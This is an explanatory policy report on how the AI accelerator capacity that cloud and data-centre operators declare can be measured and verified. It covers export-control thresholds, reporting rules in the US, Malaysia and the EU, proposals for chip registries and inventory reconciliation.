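# Verifying the AI accelerator capacity that cloud and data-centre operators declare

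## What operators declare and how accelerator capacity is counted

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Operators, the companies that run accelerators in data centres, report how many they hold to several groups. Governments want the number because export controls and reporting duties depend on it. Chip makers want to know where their products ended up, lenders take the chips as security for loans, and customers pay for time on them. Declared capacity is the figure the operator reports, either as a count of chips or as their combined computing power.

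An outsider cannot easily tell whether an operator's declared capacity is accurate, because the chips change hands several times before anyone uses them and the industry uses "capacity" to mean four different quantities.

### From the chip to the cloud customer

Accelerators reach their users inside other products. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro mount Nvidia's chips in servers, which often hold eight H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chips from the newer Blackwell generation mostly ship in racks of 72. Data-centre and cloud companies then buy the servers or racks. Google gets its TPUs more directly, buying them from the chip designer Broadcom. It uses many of them itself and rents others to cloud customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

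Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a US Senate committee that the supply chain was "very complicated and very vast", Business Today reported. Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules, but it has little knowledge of what happens to a system after they resell it. Huang also described a visit to a Malaysian data centre in connection with Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Nvidia could not get permission to open certain boxes there, and it suspended shipments to Megaspeed. A sales record lists a sealed box as a certain number of accelerators, whatever the box contains.

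Four different companies can own, host, operate and rent a single chip. The owner has paid for it, perhaps with borrowed money. The host supplies the building, electricity and cooling. The operator installs the chip, keeps it running and sells time on it to the tenant. Neoclouds, the cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, may rent both the building and the chips. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, divided the roles further. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it covered cases where different parties own the data centre, guard it, own the hardware, control electronic access and use the computing.

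Real arrangements are just as complicated. The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles public data on AI computing, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. According to Epoch AI's explanation of its chip sales estimates, Nvidia's cloud division mostly runs on chips that Nvidia sold and then rented back. Some companies have no outside tenants. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" instead of "cloud" to include firms like Meta that mainly supply themselves.

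An owner, a host, an operator and a tenant can each truthfully say they "have" the same 10,000 accelerators, and adding up their statements gives 40,000. Anyone compiling a total has to choose one role and count only by that role. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's index, leaves out tenants where it has already counted the operator. Epoch AI tracks owners in its data on AI companies, and notes that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use.

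### Four quantities with one name

Accelerator capacity can be counted in four ways. The simplest is the number of chips. Nameplate computing power is that number multiplied by the peak speed the maker states for each chip. Operators also describe sites by electrical power, in megawatts. Delivered output is the computing the chips actually perform over a period, which depends on how heavily they are used and how well they are run.

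The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, shows how far these measures diverge. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents (its computing power expressed as a number of H100s) and about 1.1 gigawatts. The other two values below assume that every chip there is a Trainium2 and that the site runs at 40 per cent of its peak.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | New Carlisle |
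|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count them | About 1.04 million |
| Nameplate computing power | Chips × stated peak speed | About 700,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electrical power | Rating of the site | About 1.1 GW |
| Delivered output | Operations performed in a period | About 4.8 × 10²⁵ eight-bit operations a day |

The chip count relies on a conversion rate from the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, in which 125,000 Trainium2 chips count as 84,250 H100s, or 0.674 H100s each. Dividing 700,000 H100 equivalents by 0.674 gives 1.04 million Trainium2 chips. At 500 watts each, they would draw about 520 megawatts. A whole site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so this one would draw about 1.04 gigawatts. That is close to the stated 1.1 gigawatts, which suggests the assumption about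 the chips is roughly right.

A declared accelerator count that doesn't name its unit can be off by a factor of two even if the operator is honest. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two. Epoch AI puts the total at 3 million packages, the unit that a buyer installs.

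Chip counts and computing power also grow at different rates. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix shifted to more powerful chips (Josh You, Epoch, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

Megawatts are an even less precise measure of computing capacity. A 100-megawatt site where the chips account for half the power could hold about 71,000 H100s at 700 watts each, or 125,000 A100s, the previous generation, at 400 watts each. Those A100s would together equal only about 39,000 H100s. But megawatts are often the only figure available. Epoch AI has to convert OpenAI's power figures into chips by assuming that each year's additions matched Nvidia's sales mix for that year, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. By this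 kind of estimate, OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

### Two formulas for computing power

US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying the operation rate by the bit length is meant to offset the difference in speed. An H100 performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,975 × 8 = 15,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so the product is the same. These are "dense" rates, which count operations performed without skipping any zeros. Brochures often print a "sparse" rate twice as high,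 which applies only when half of the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros that the chip can skip.

TPP was first used to classify individual chips. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a chip in the controlled class 3A090.a. The H100 has more than three times that. A fleet's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. A US rule of November 2026, for example, requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

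AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the marketed figure of 15,800 TPP per H100, so it takes 760 H100s to exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 759.5). With the unrounded specification of 15,832 TPP, it takes 758. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press figure of about 750, and the three counts differ only because of rounding.

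Precision matters much more for Blackwell Ultra, the upgraded Blackwell that Nvidia began selling in mid-2025. Nvidia rates the version in its 72-chip racks at roughly 5,000 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the bit length therefore triples the speed, whereas it only doubles the speed of an H100. The 8-bit rate gives 40,000 TPP per chip and a limit of 300 chips, while the 4-bit rate gives 60,000 TPP and a limit of 200. US rules use the highest TPP a chip can reach, so the legal limit is 200 chips, and three full racks (216 chips) exceed it. An operator with 250 of these chips holds 15 million TPP by the legal method, but would appear to hold 10 million if it used the 8-bit figure without disclosing it.

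Researchers mostly use the other formula, the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's)

The capacity of a mixed fleet is the sum of the capacities of its chip models. In an example from Epoch AI's sales documentation, the seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is now widely used for both training and running models. It adds that the choice rarely matters, since speed usually doubles when the bit length halves. Blackwell Ultra is an exception. A fleet of 300 comes to about 760 H100e, the same as the threshold fleet of H100s, but has 18 million TPP.

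Neither formula includes memory or the links between chips, which determine performance for some work. Epoch has built a second index for "agentic inference", in which a model keeps a long text in memory while it works through a task. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold by this index in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, when Epoch tested the index with the model Kimi K3, a Blackwell Ultra system reached only about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

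### How many accelerators there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (8 January 2026) estimated cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The hardware would need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Epoch AI's updates from autumn 2026 give growth rates but no new total. Epoch finds that capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the January figure of "more than 15 million" H100e describes the end of 2025, and the stock kept growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Li reports, it stood near 24 million in mid-2026. Cuofano, a business writer, puts the major technology companies at 21.3 million by the end of 2025 in *The State of AI Compute* (2026), which would imply about 34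 million at the same growth rate. His number deserves less weight because he gives only a headline figure, while Epoch publishes its method in detail. But the January figure was a minimum, so a fair guess for mid-2026 is between 24 and 34 million.

To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI takes the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each share by an estimated price. Huang's own figures through October 2025, which exclude China, were 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell packages. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15 per cent below Huang's, which is respectable for an estimate of this kind, but Nvidia's chips are the easiest to estimate and Amazon's are the hardest. Most of Epoch's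 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it.

The estimate is designed to count delivered chips, including those not yet switched on or since taken out of service, and to omit gaming GPUs. However, Chinese technology companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs for AI in a single year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*.

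Estimates from sales are far too coarse for checking an individual operator. One per cent of the January total of 15 million H100e is 150,000, while Colossus 1 had about 100,000 in September 2024, when it was the largest known AI data centre. The margin of error could therefore hide a site of that size. Sales estimates do help show where to look. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so these five companies' records would cover most of the stock. The remaining 29 per cent, more than 4 million H100e on the January total, belongs to many smaller owners.

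### How a declaration can be false, and who gains

A declaration can list chips that are not there. It can leave out chips that are. It can go on listing chips that have failed or gone for scrap, and it can credit working chips with more computing than they deliver. For the count alone:

working chips = declared − absent − failed or scrapped + undeclared

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips. Of these, 600 do not exist and 400 are dead, while another 1,000 work in a hall that the operator did not declare. The number of working chips is 10,000 − 600 − 400 + 1,000 = 10,000. The declared total is correct, but the declaration is wrong about 2,000 chips, so checking the total alone gives only weak evidence that the declaration is accurate.

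A chip count misses shortfalls in what each chip delivers, which can result from poor cooling, a slow network or a cheaper model declared as a better one. The H20, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, counts as about 0.15 H100e in Epoch's data. A thousand H20s declared as H100s would pass a chip count but supply only about 150 H100e.

Borrowers, cloud providers and subsidy applicants all have reasons to overstate their capacity. Epoch assumes an H100 costs $25,000, so a borrower who declares 1,000 that don't exist adds $25 million to the collateral for a loan. A cloud provider can charge for machines it doesn't have or promise the same machines to two customers. A subsidy applicant gains if the grant rises with the size of the installation. All three also have a reason to keep counting chips that have failed.

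Operators have a reason to understate their capacity if they want to stay below a threshold or avoid applying for a licence, or if their chips arrived illegally. The limit in the November 2026 rule covers linked data centres together, so an operator could also stay under it by declaring each site correctly but hiding the link. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies' reports on themselves may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure the results are growing.

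The same company can be tempted to overstate its capacity to one party and understate it to another. An operator with 1,000 H100s, all of them open to a Chinese tenant, has 15.8 million TPP. It might tell its bank that it has 1,200 H100s and the licensing authority that it has 750, or 11.85 million TPP. Each figure looks plausible by itself, and the discrepancy appears only if the bank and the authority compare the figures.

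## The rules that require operators to report accelerators

A licensing authority can compare an operator's figures with the bank's only if a law requires someone to file them. US and EU rules require reports of related figures, but none of the rules described here requires operators to report regularly how many accelerators they have installed. US exporters report some of what they ship, and European operators report how much energy they use. Malaysia has announced a reporting requirement that would apply directly to data centres.

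### The 12 million TPP threshold

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency still collects comments. The rule is meant to stop "restricted companies" from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

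A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre where restricted companies can use more than 12 million TPP, or 760 H100s. The size of the site does not matter. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company stays below the threshold, at 11.1 million TPP. TPP measures speed, so 800 H100s count as 12.6 million TPP whether the customer rents them for a day or a year. To know whether it is below the threshold, the operator has to track how much computing power each customer can use. Companies will have to devise a reliable way of doing this themselves, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

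Sites count together if they are "linked data centres", which means that physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence.

Honest operators could still arrive at different totals. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, the operator could count a total processing performance of 7.9 million or 15.8 million, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear instruction on whether to add the two rentals. Operators could also disagree about which sites are linked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data. On that wording, two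 sites that only hold each other's backups would count as one. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both join the three conditions with "and", which is probably right.

An operator can also cross the threshold without receiving new chips, by renting more of its existing machines to restricted companies. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, and the operator or owner needs a licence for it. Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to read it as including anything above 12 million TPP. Applying for a licence is the main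 occasion when an operator, rather than its supplier, would presumably have to tell BIS how much computing it provides.

BIS's authority over operators is less settled than its authority over exporters. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. If a court preferred the older reading, the duties of operators would be the most likely to be struck down.

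### When a data centre will not answer

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which would ordinarily give suppliers a reason not to ask. BIS prevents this with a presumption, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

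A data centre that does not answer may therefore lose its supply of chips. However, the information concerns the identity of the customers, so a data centre could hand over complete and accurate customer files and still misstate how many accelerators it has, or how many of them a Chinese tenant can use. The supplier is the first to judge the answer, and it earns money if the shipment goes ahead. According to National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks so that the agency can examine them later.

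Private contracts may require more than the rule does. Katten advises operators to track the computing allocated to each group of customers across linked sites, and to write audit rights into their contracts. It also advises lenders to check export compliance when they review a borrower. A lender who did so could compare the number of chips pledged as collateral with the number the borrower reports for export purposes.

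### Monthly reports on shipments to US-owned data centres

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the shipments are reported. Greenberg Traurig and A&O Shearman say the exporter must report them. Katten says the same in the body of its article, but its opening summary puts the duty on the recipients.

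The exporter reports to BIS by the first business day of the month after the transaction, so the first reports fell due on 1 December 2026. Greenberg Traurig list the contents:

- each party to the transaction, its role and its parent companies' headquarters
- the final destination and any end user other than the recipient
- each product's export classification, name and product code, its TPP and the quantity
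- the date of each export, re-export or transfer within the country

BIS can calculate the computing power of every shipment from the product code, the TPP and the quantity. It cannot track individual chips, because the list contains no serial numbers and every unit of a model has the same product code.

Suppose an exporter ships 1,000 H100s to a US company's data centre in Malaysia. The report lists 1,000 units and 15.8 million TPP. Over the next year, 100 of the chips fail and an employee smuggles out another 200. Neither event leads to a report, so the file at BIS still lists 1,000 chips when only 700 working chips remain. A lawful transfer within Malaysia would lead to another report or a licence application.

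The reports are more useful for spotting an excess. If the same operator declares 1,200 H100s, the other 200 must have come from somewhere else. The reports do not cover shipments before 19 November 2026, so those chips may have arrived legally before then. That explanation will become less plausible over time for newer chip models.

The threshold does not apply to computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users of shops and social media. To rely on this exception, the supplier must send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a separate report identifying the customer, the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) the data centre provides and the checks the supplier made. The TPP figure is closer to declared capacity than a shipping record is, because it describes what the customer can use. The law firm Katten advises clients to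 confirm that the exception is available, because the rule's preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

### What the January 2026 rule tests

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, does require independent tests. Under this rule, BIS decides each application to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

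A testing laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and connection speed are at or below the values in the licence application.

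None of this establishes how many chips are in the shipment. The test also detects only chips that are more powerful than described, since a weaker chip is still "at or below" the stated values. That is sensible for export control, where the danger is a chip that is too powerful. A lender or cloud customer worries that a chip is too weak, and would need the laboratory to confirm a minimum.

The rule does depend on quantities elsewhere. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States:

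permitted exports = 0.5 × US shipments since launch

An exporter that has shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers may therefore send up to 200,000 to China. If it overstated its US shipments by 10,000, it could send another 5,000. The exporter supplies the US figure itself, but BIS undertakes to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the application, using any method it thinks appropriate and at no set frequency.

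No provision requires a count of the chips after they arrive. Before export, the applicant describes the buyer's physical security and lists the remote users it intends to serve in China and six other countries. Exporters may also make little use of this route. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

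### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify after delivery whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. These terms come from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

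A mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, such as a feature that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with it. It could also be a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination. An inventory would check an operator's number because an auditor would count the chips on site. However, Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads it as one of about four options, any of which would be enough, with the Commerce Department choosing among them. Rehman also points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and an operator with notice can move equipment before the auditors arrive.

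The bill's supporters want to know where exported chips end up. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Eastland quotes, argued that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag that reveals which country it goes to. The investigation of Megaspeed for export violations has strengthened their case. Such a tag would help establish that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not whether the chip works.

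Nvidia's published objection concerns security. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, an August 2025 company post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building hidden access or remote shut-off into chips would help hackers and damage trust in US technology. This argument has some force against mechanisms inside the chip, particularly any that could disable it, but none against an inventory done by people with a list, which the March text also allows.

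The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The day before, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Just before Scott's approval became known, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The odds are presumably better now. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the March deadline intact, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

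### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister announced on 12 November 2026 that data centres in the country would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. He left open whether they must give models and serial numbers, and whether anyone will inspect them.

If a report omitted the chip model, 10,000 H100s and 10,000 of the much weaker A100s would produce the same import figure. The electricity figure could help tell them apart, since a site with the H100s would need about 14 megawatts and one with the A100s about 8. That works only if the machines are busy, because a half-idle H100 site may draw no more than an A100 site at full load. Imports also differ from holdings, since an operator can resell or scrap chips. A law that covered only GPUs in the strict sense would miss Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

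The plan may be most useful for comparison with the US data. Malaysia is one of the five countries in the November rule, so BIS will hold exporters' reports and licence applications for many of the chips that Malaysian data centres declare as imports. If exporters reported sending 50,000 chips to Malaysia and data centres there declared 42,000 imports, investigators would need to account for the other 8,000. The comparison requires both governments to share their figures and classify the products in the same way.

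### The European data-centre database

The EU already requires operators to report regularly, but about energy. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which supplements the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report to a European database every year. The first deadline was 15 September 2024, and later ones fall on 15 May.

Operators report their installed IT power demand, floor area, energy and water consumption, waste heat reuse, renewable energy, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. No indicator counts accelerators. The server capacity figure comes from a performance test designed around ordinary processors, memory and storage, so it is a poor guide to the computing power of GPUs. A site filled with H100s could report the same IT power demand as one filled with web servers.

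Many operators failed to report even their energy data. According to the European Commission's first technical report on the scheme, published in 2025, only roughly a third of the data centres that should have reported did so. An authority that relied on the database to list sites would therefore have missed most of them in the first round. The regulation does not require operators to have their figures checked by an outside auditor before submitting them.

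### US reporting duties that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second at a single site, or about 50,600 H100s at their 8-bit speed, some 67 times the equivalent threshold in the November 2026 rule. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reporting, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and BIS never finalised the proposal. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required reports from data-centre companies with special authorisation to receive chips. Mondaq notes that some of them would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, which they could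 have shown only by totalling their chips by location. BIS never enforced that rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

### Which reported numbers anyone checks

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom and how often | Check of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 2026: monthly reports | Exporter | Chips shipped to US-owned recipients in five countries | BIS, monthly | No routine check specified |
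| US, November 2026: recommender exception | Supplier | Customer and TPP provided | BIS, to claim the exception | No routine check specified |
| US, January 2026 | Exporter | US shipments and chip specifications | BIS, with each application | BIS confirms "relevant elements"; a laboratory tests specifications only |
| Chip Security Act (not law on 4 December 2026) | For the Commerce Department to settle | Evidence of whether chips have been diverted | For the Commerce Department to settle | On-site inventory is one option |
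| Malaysia (announced) | Data centres | GPU imports and power use | Government; interval not announced | Left open |
| EU, 2024 | Operators of sites from 500 kW | Energy, water and general IT capacity | European database, yearly | No outside audit required |

Under every rule in force, the figure is first reported by a company with a stake in it. The US reports also record chips when they ship, so they become less accurate as chips fail, move or disappear. Only the January 2026 rule commits an agency to confirming reported figures, and those figures cover the exporter's sales in the United States. An official count of the chips in an operator's building could come only from the Chip Security Act, if the Commerce Department chooses to require inventories, or from Malaysia, if its law provides for inspections.

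## How a registry tracks accelerators and reconciles its records

A registry of accelerators is a record of who holds each chip and where. Holders must update it whenever they sell, move or scrap a chip, so it should stay accurate after delivery, unlike a shipping report. Many countries keep a similar record of cars. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several accelerator registries. The proposals differ on which chips to include and who should be in charge, but the registries would work in much the same way.

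### The life of one entry

The table gives one workable set of registry entries for an Nvidia H200 that ends up in a Malaysian data centre. The entries combine features of several proposals.

| Event | Who reports it | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nvidia | Chip number, model, peak speed, memory, date and place of packaging |
| Sale to a server maker | Nvidia and the server maker | New holder, date, invoice number |
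| Assembly | Server maker | Numbers of the board and server that now contain the chip |
| Delivery and installation | Server maker and operator | Owner, host, operator, building, date of installation |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner, date, new address if the chip moves |
| Move | Operator | Both addresses, dates of departure and arrival |
| Repair or replacement | Operator and repairer | Number of the chip removed, where it went, number of the chip put in its place |
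| Scrapping | Operator and recycler | Date, method, proof of destruction |

Both the seller and the buyer report a sale, because otherwise a seller could register 100 chips to a buyer who never received them, and keep the chips. The seller remains the registered holder until the buyer confirms. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the same principle to wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. If wafers go missing between two plants, the most recent holder is responsible for them.

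The entry made at manufacture matters most, because a chip that never receives one is missing from every later step, so someone has to check the manufacturer's figures. Shavit thinks that counting the world's output of advanced chips may be fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also monitor the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. An H200 has six of these stacks, so 600,000 stacks are enough for 100,000 chips. If Nvidia received that many stacks but registered only 90,000 H200s, inspectors would ask about the other 60,000 stacks. Those could be in a warehouse, in another chip model, scrapped, or in 10,000 unregistered H200s.

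US law already contains parts of this system. The December 2025 version of BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, the part of the export regulations on reporting, requires foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) to report every quarter how many controlled chips they sold to each authorised designer. They may leave out designers on an approved list, so the reports do not add up to total production. The regulations also require serial numbers for high-performance computers exported to certain countries and in any required reports of thermal camera exports. The new monthly accelerator reports do not include serial numbers, although exporters of much cheaper goods have supplied them for years.

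### Chip, board, server or rack

A registry could assign a number to each chip, each board that carries chips, each server or each rack. Numbering larger units takes less work, since a fleet of 72,000 Blackwell Ultra chips needs 72,000 entries by chip but only 1,000 by rack.

A rack keeps its number even when somebody changes its contents. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in 18 removable trays of four. If an employee sold two trays from each of 50 racks, the operator would still have 50 numbered racks. A registry would count them as 3,600 chips, but they would hold only 3,200.

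A registry of individual chips would catch a theft as soon as somebody read the chip numbers, but honest repairs also put it out of date. If a technician takes a working chip from server A to mend server B and doesn't report it, an inspector who opens server B will find a chip registered to server A, which is also what fraud would look like. Technicians sometimes replace a whole board, which changes eight chip numbers at once in a typical H100 server.

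The practical solution is to give every part at every level its own number and record which part contains which. Each chip's entry lists its board, each board's entry lists its server, and so on up to the building. Inspectors can then scan the label on every rack and read chip numbers only in a sample of racks. The lowest level should be the package rather than the die, so that a two-die Blackwell chip counts once.

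### What a serial number revealed in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg News showed how much can be learned from one serial number, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation, and has ties to companies that invested in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shipping Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence.

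Bloomberg's reporters started from a 96 million yuan loan that Shanghai Innovation Bank had made to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, which offered hardware at the site as collateral. The loan documents, which went to Chinese regulators, included a serial number. The reporters entered it in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the product. The model name matched a GB300 NVL72. They gave Gigabyte the serial number and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, and the reporters traced the rack no further.

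The serial number identified the product and its maker, but it could not identify the first buyer or the route to Shanghai. It also did not prove that the rack was in Shanghai, because a borrower can copy a number from a label on somebody else's machine. A cryptographic identity stored inside the chip would be much harder to copy. A serial number also cannot show that the rack still contains 72 working chips.

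The missing fact was presumably in Gigabyte's sales records. Under a registry, Gigabyte would have reported the buyer at the time of sale, and an investigator with access could have followed the rack from one confirmed holder to the next. The trail would still have ended at the first unreported resale, but the last confirmed holder would have been a named company that had to explain where the rack was.

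Gigabyte's refusal also shows why manufacturers may resist a registry. Competitors could use a list of buyers and delivery dates to see who is expanding and who might want a better offer. This is a good reason not to publish the registry, but a weak reason to withhold it from regulators, who already receive buyers' names in licence applications. For lenders, a service that shows only whether another lender already has a claim on a given serial number could be enough. Regulators also lack commercial information from further up the supply chain. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that BIS cannot check exporters' claims about factory capacity without seeing the foundries' order books and internal communications. American customers have reason to complain to BIS about delays, but foundries have no incentive to volunteer how they allocate capacity.

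Other records from the Shanghai site show how much harder tracing is without serial numbers. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips there. The documents gave model names with a Gigabyte prefix but no serial numbers to look up. Kezhan also received an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers. At $264,108 each, they were too expensive to be storage chassis, but the price was about right for servers with Hopper chips. Dividing the total by the unit price gives about 42 machines, or some 336 chips if each held eight. The contradictory entries justify an investigation but cannot prove what was shipped.

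### The stock equation

Serial numbers identify individual chips. To check a total, an auditor uses the equation that shops use for goods on their shelves and nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements

Suppose an operator starts the year with 8,000 H100s. It receives 3,000, sells 600 and scraps 400:

8,000 + 3,000 − 600 − 400 = 10,000

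If the operator declares 10,300 at the end of the year, the auditor has 300 chips to explain. The auditor has to do the calculation separately for each model, since otherwise a missing H200 could cancel out an extra A100.

Each transfer out should also appear as a receipt in another holder's records. If the operator reports selling 600 chips and its customers report receiving 550, the other 50 are in transit, misrecorded or missing. Transfers cancel out across all holders, so their combined stock should equal all the chips ever made minus those retired.

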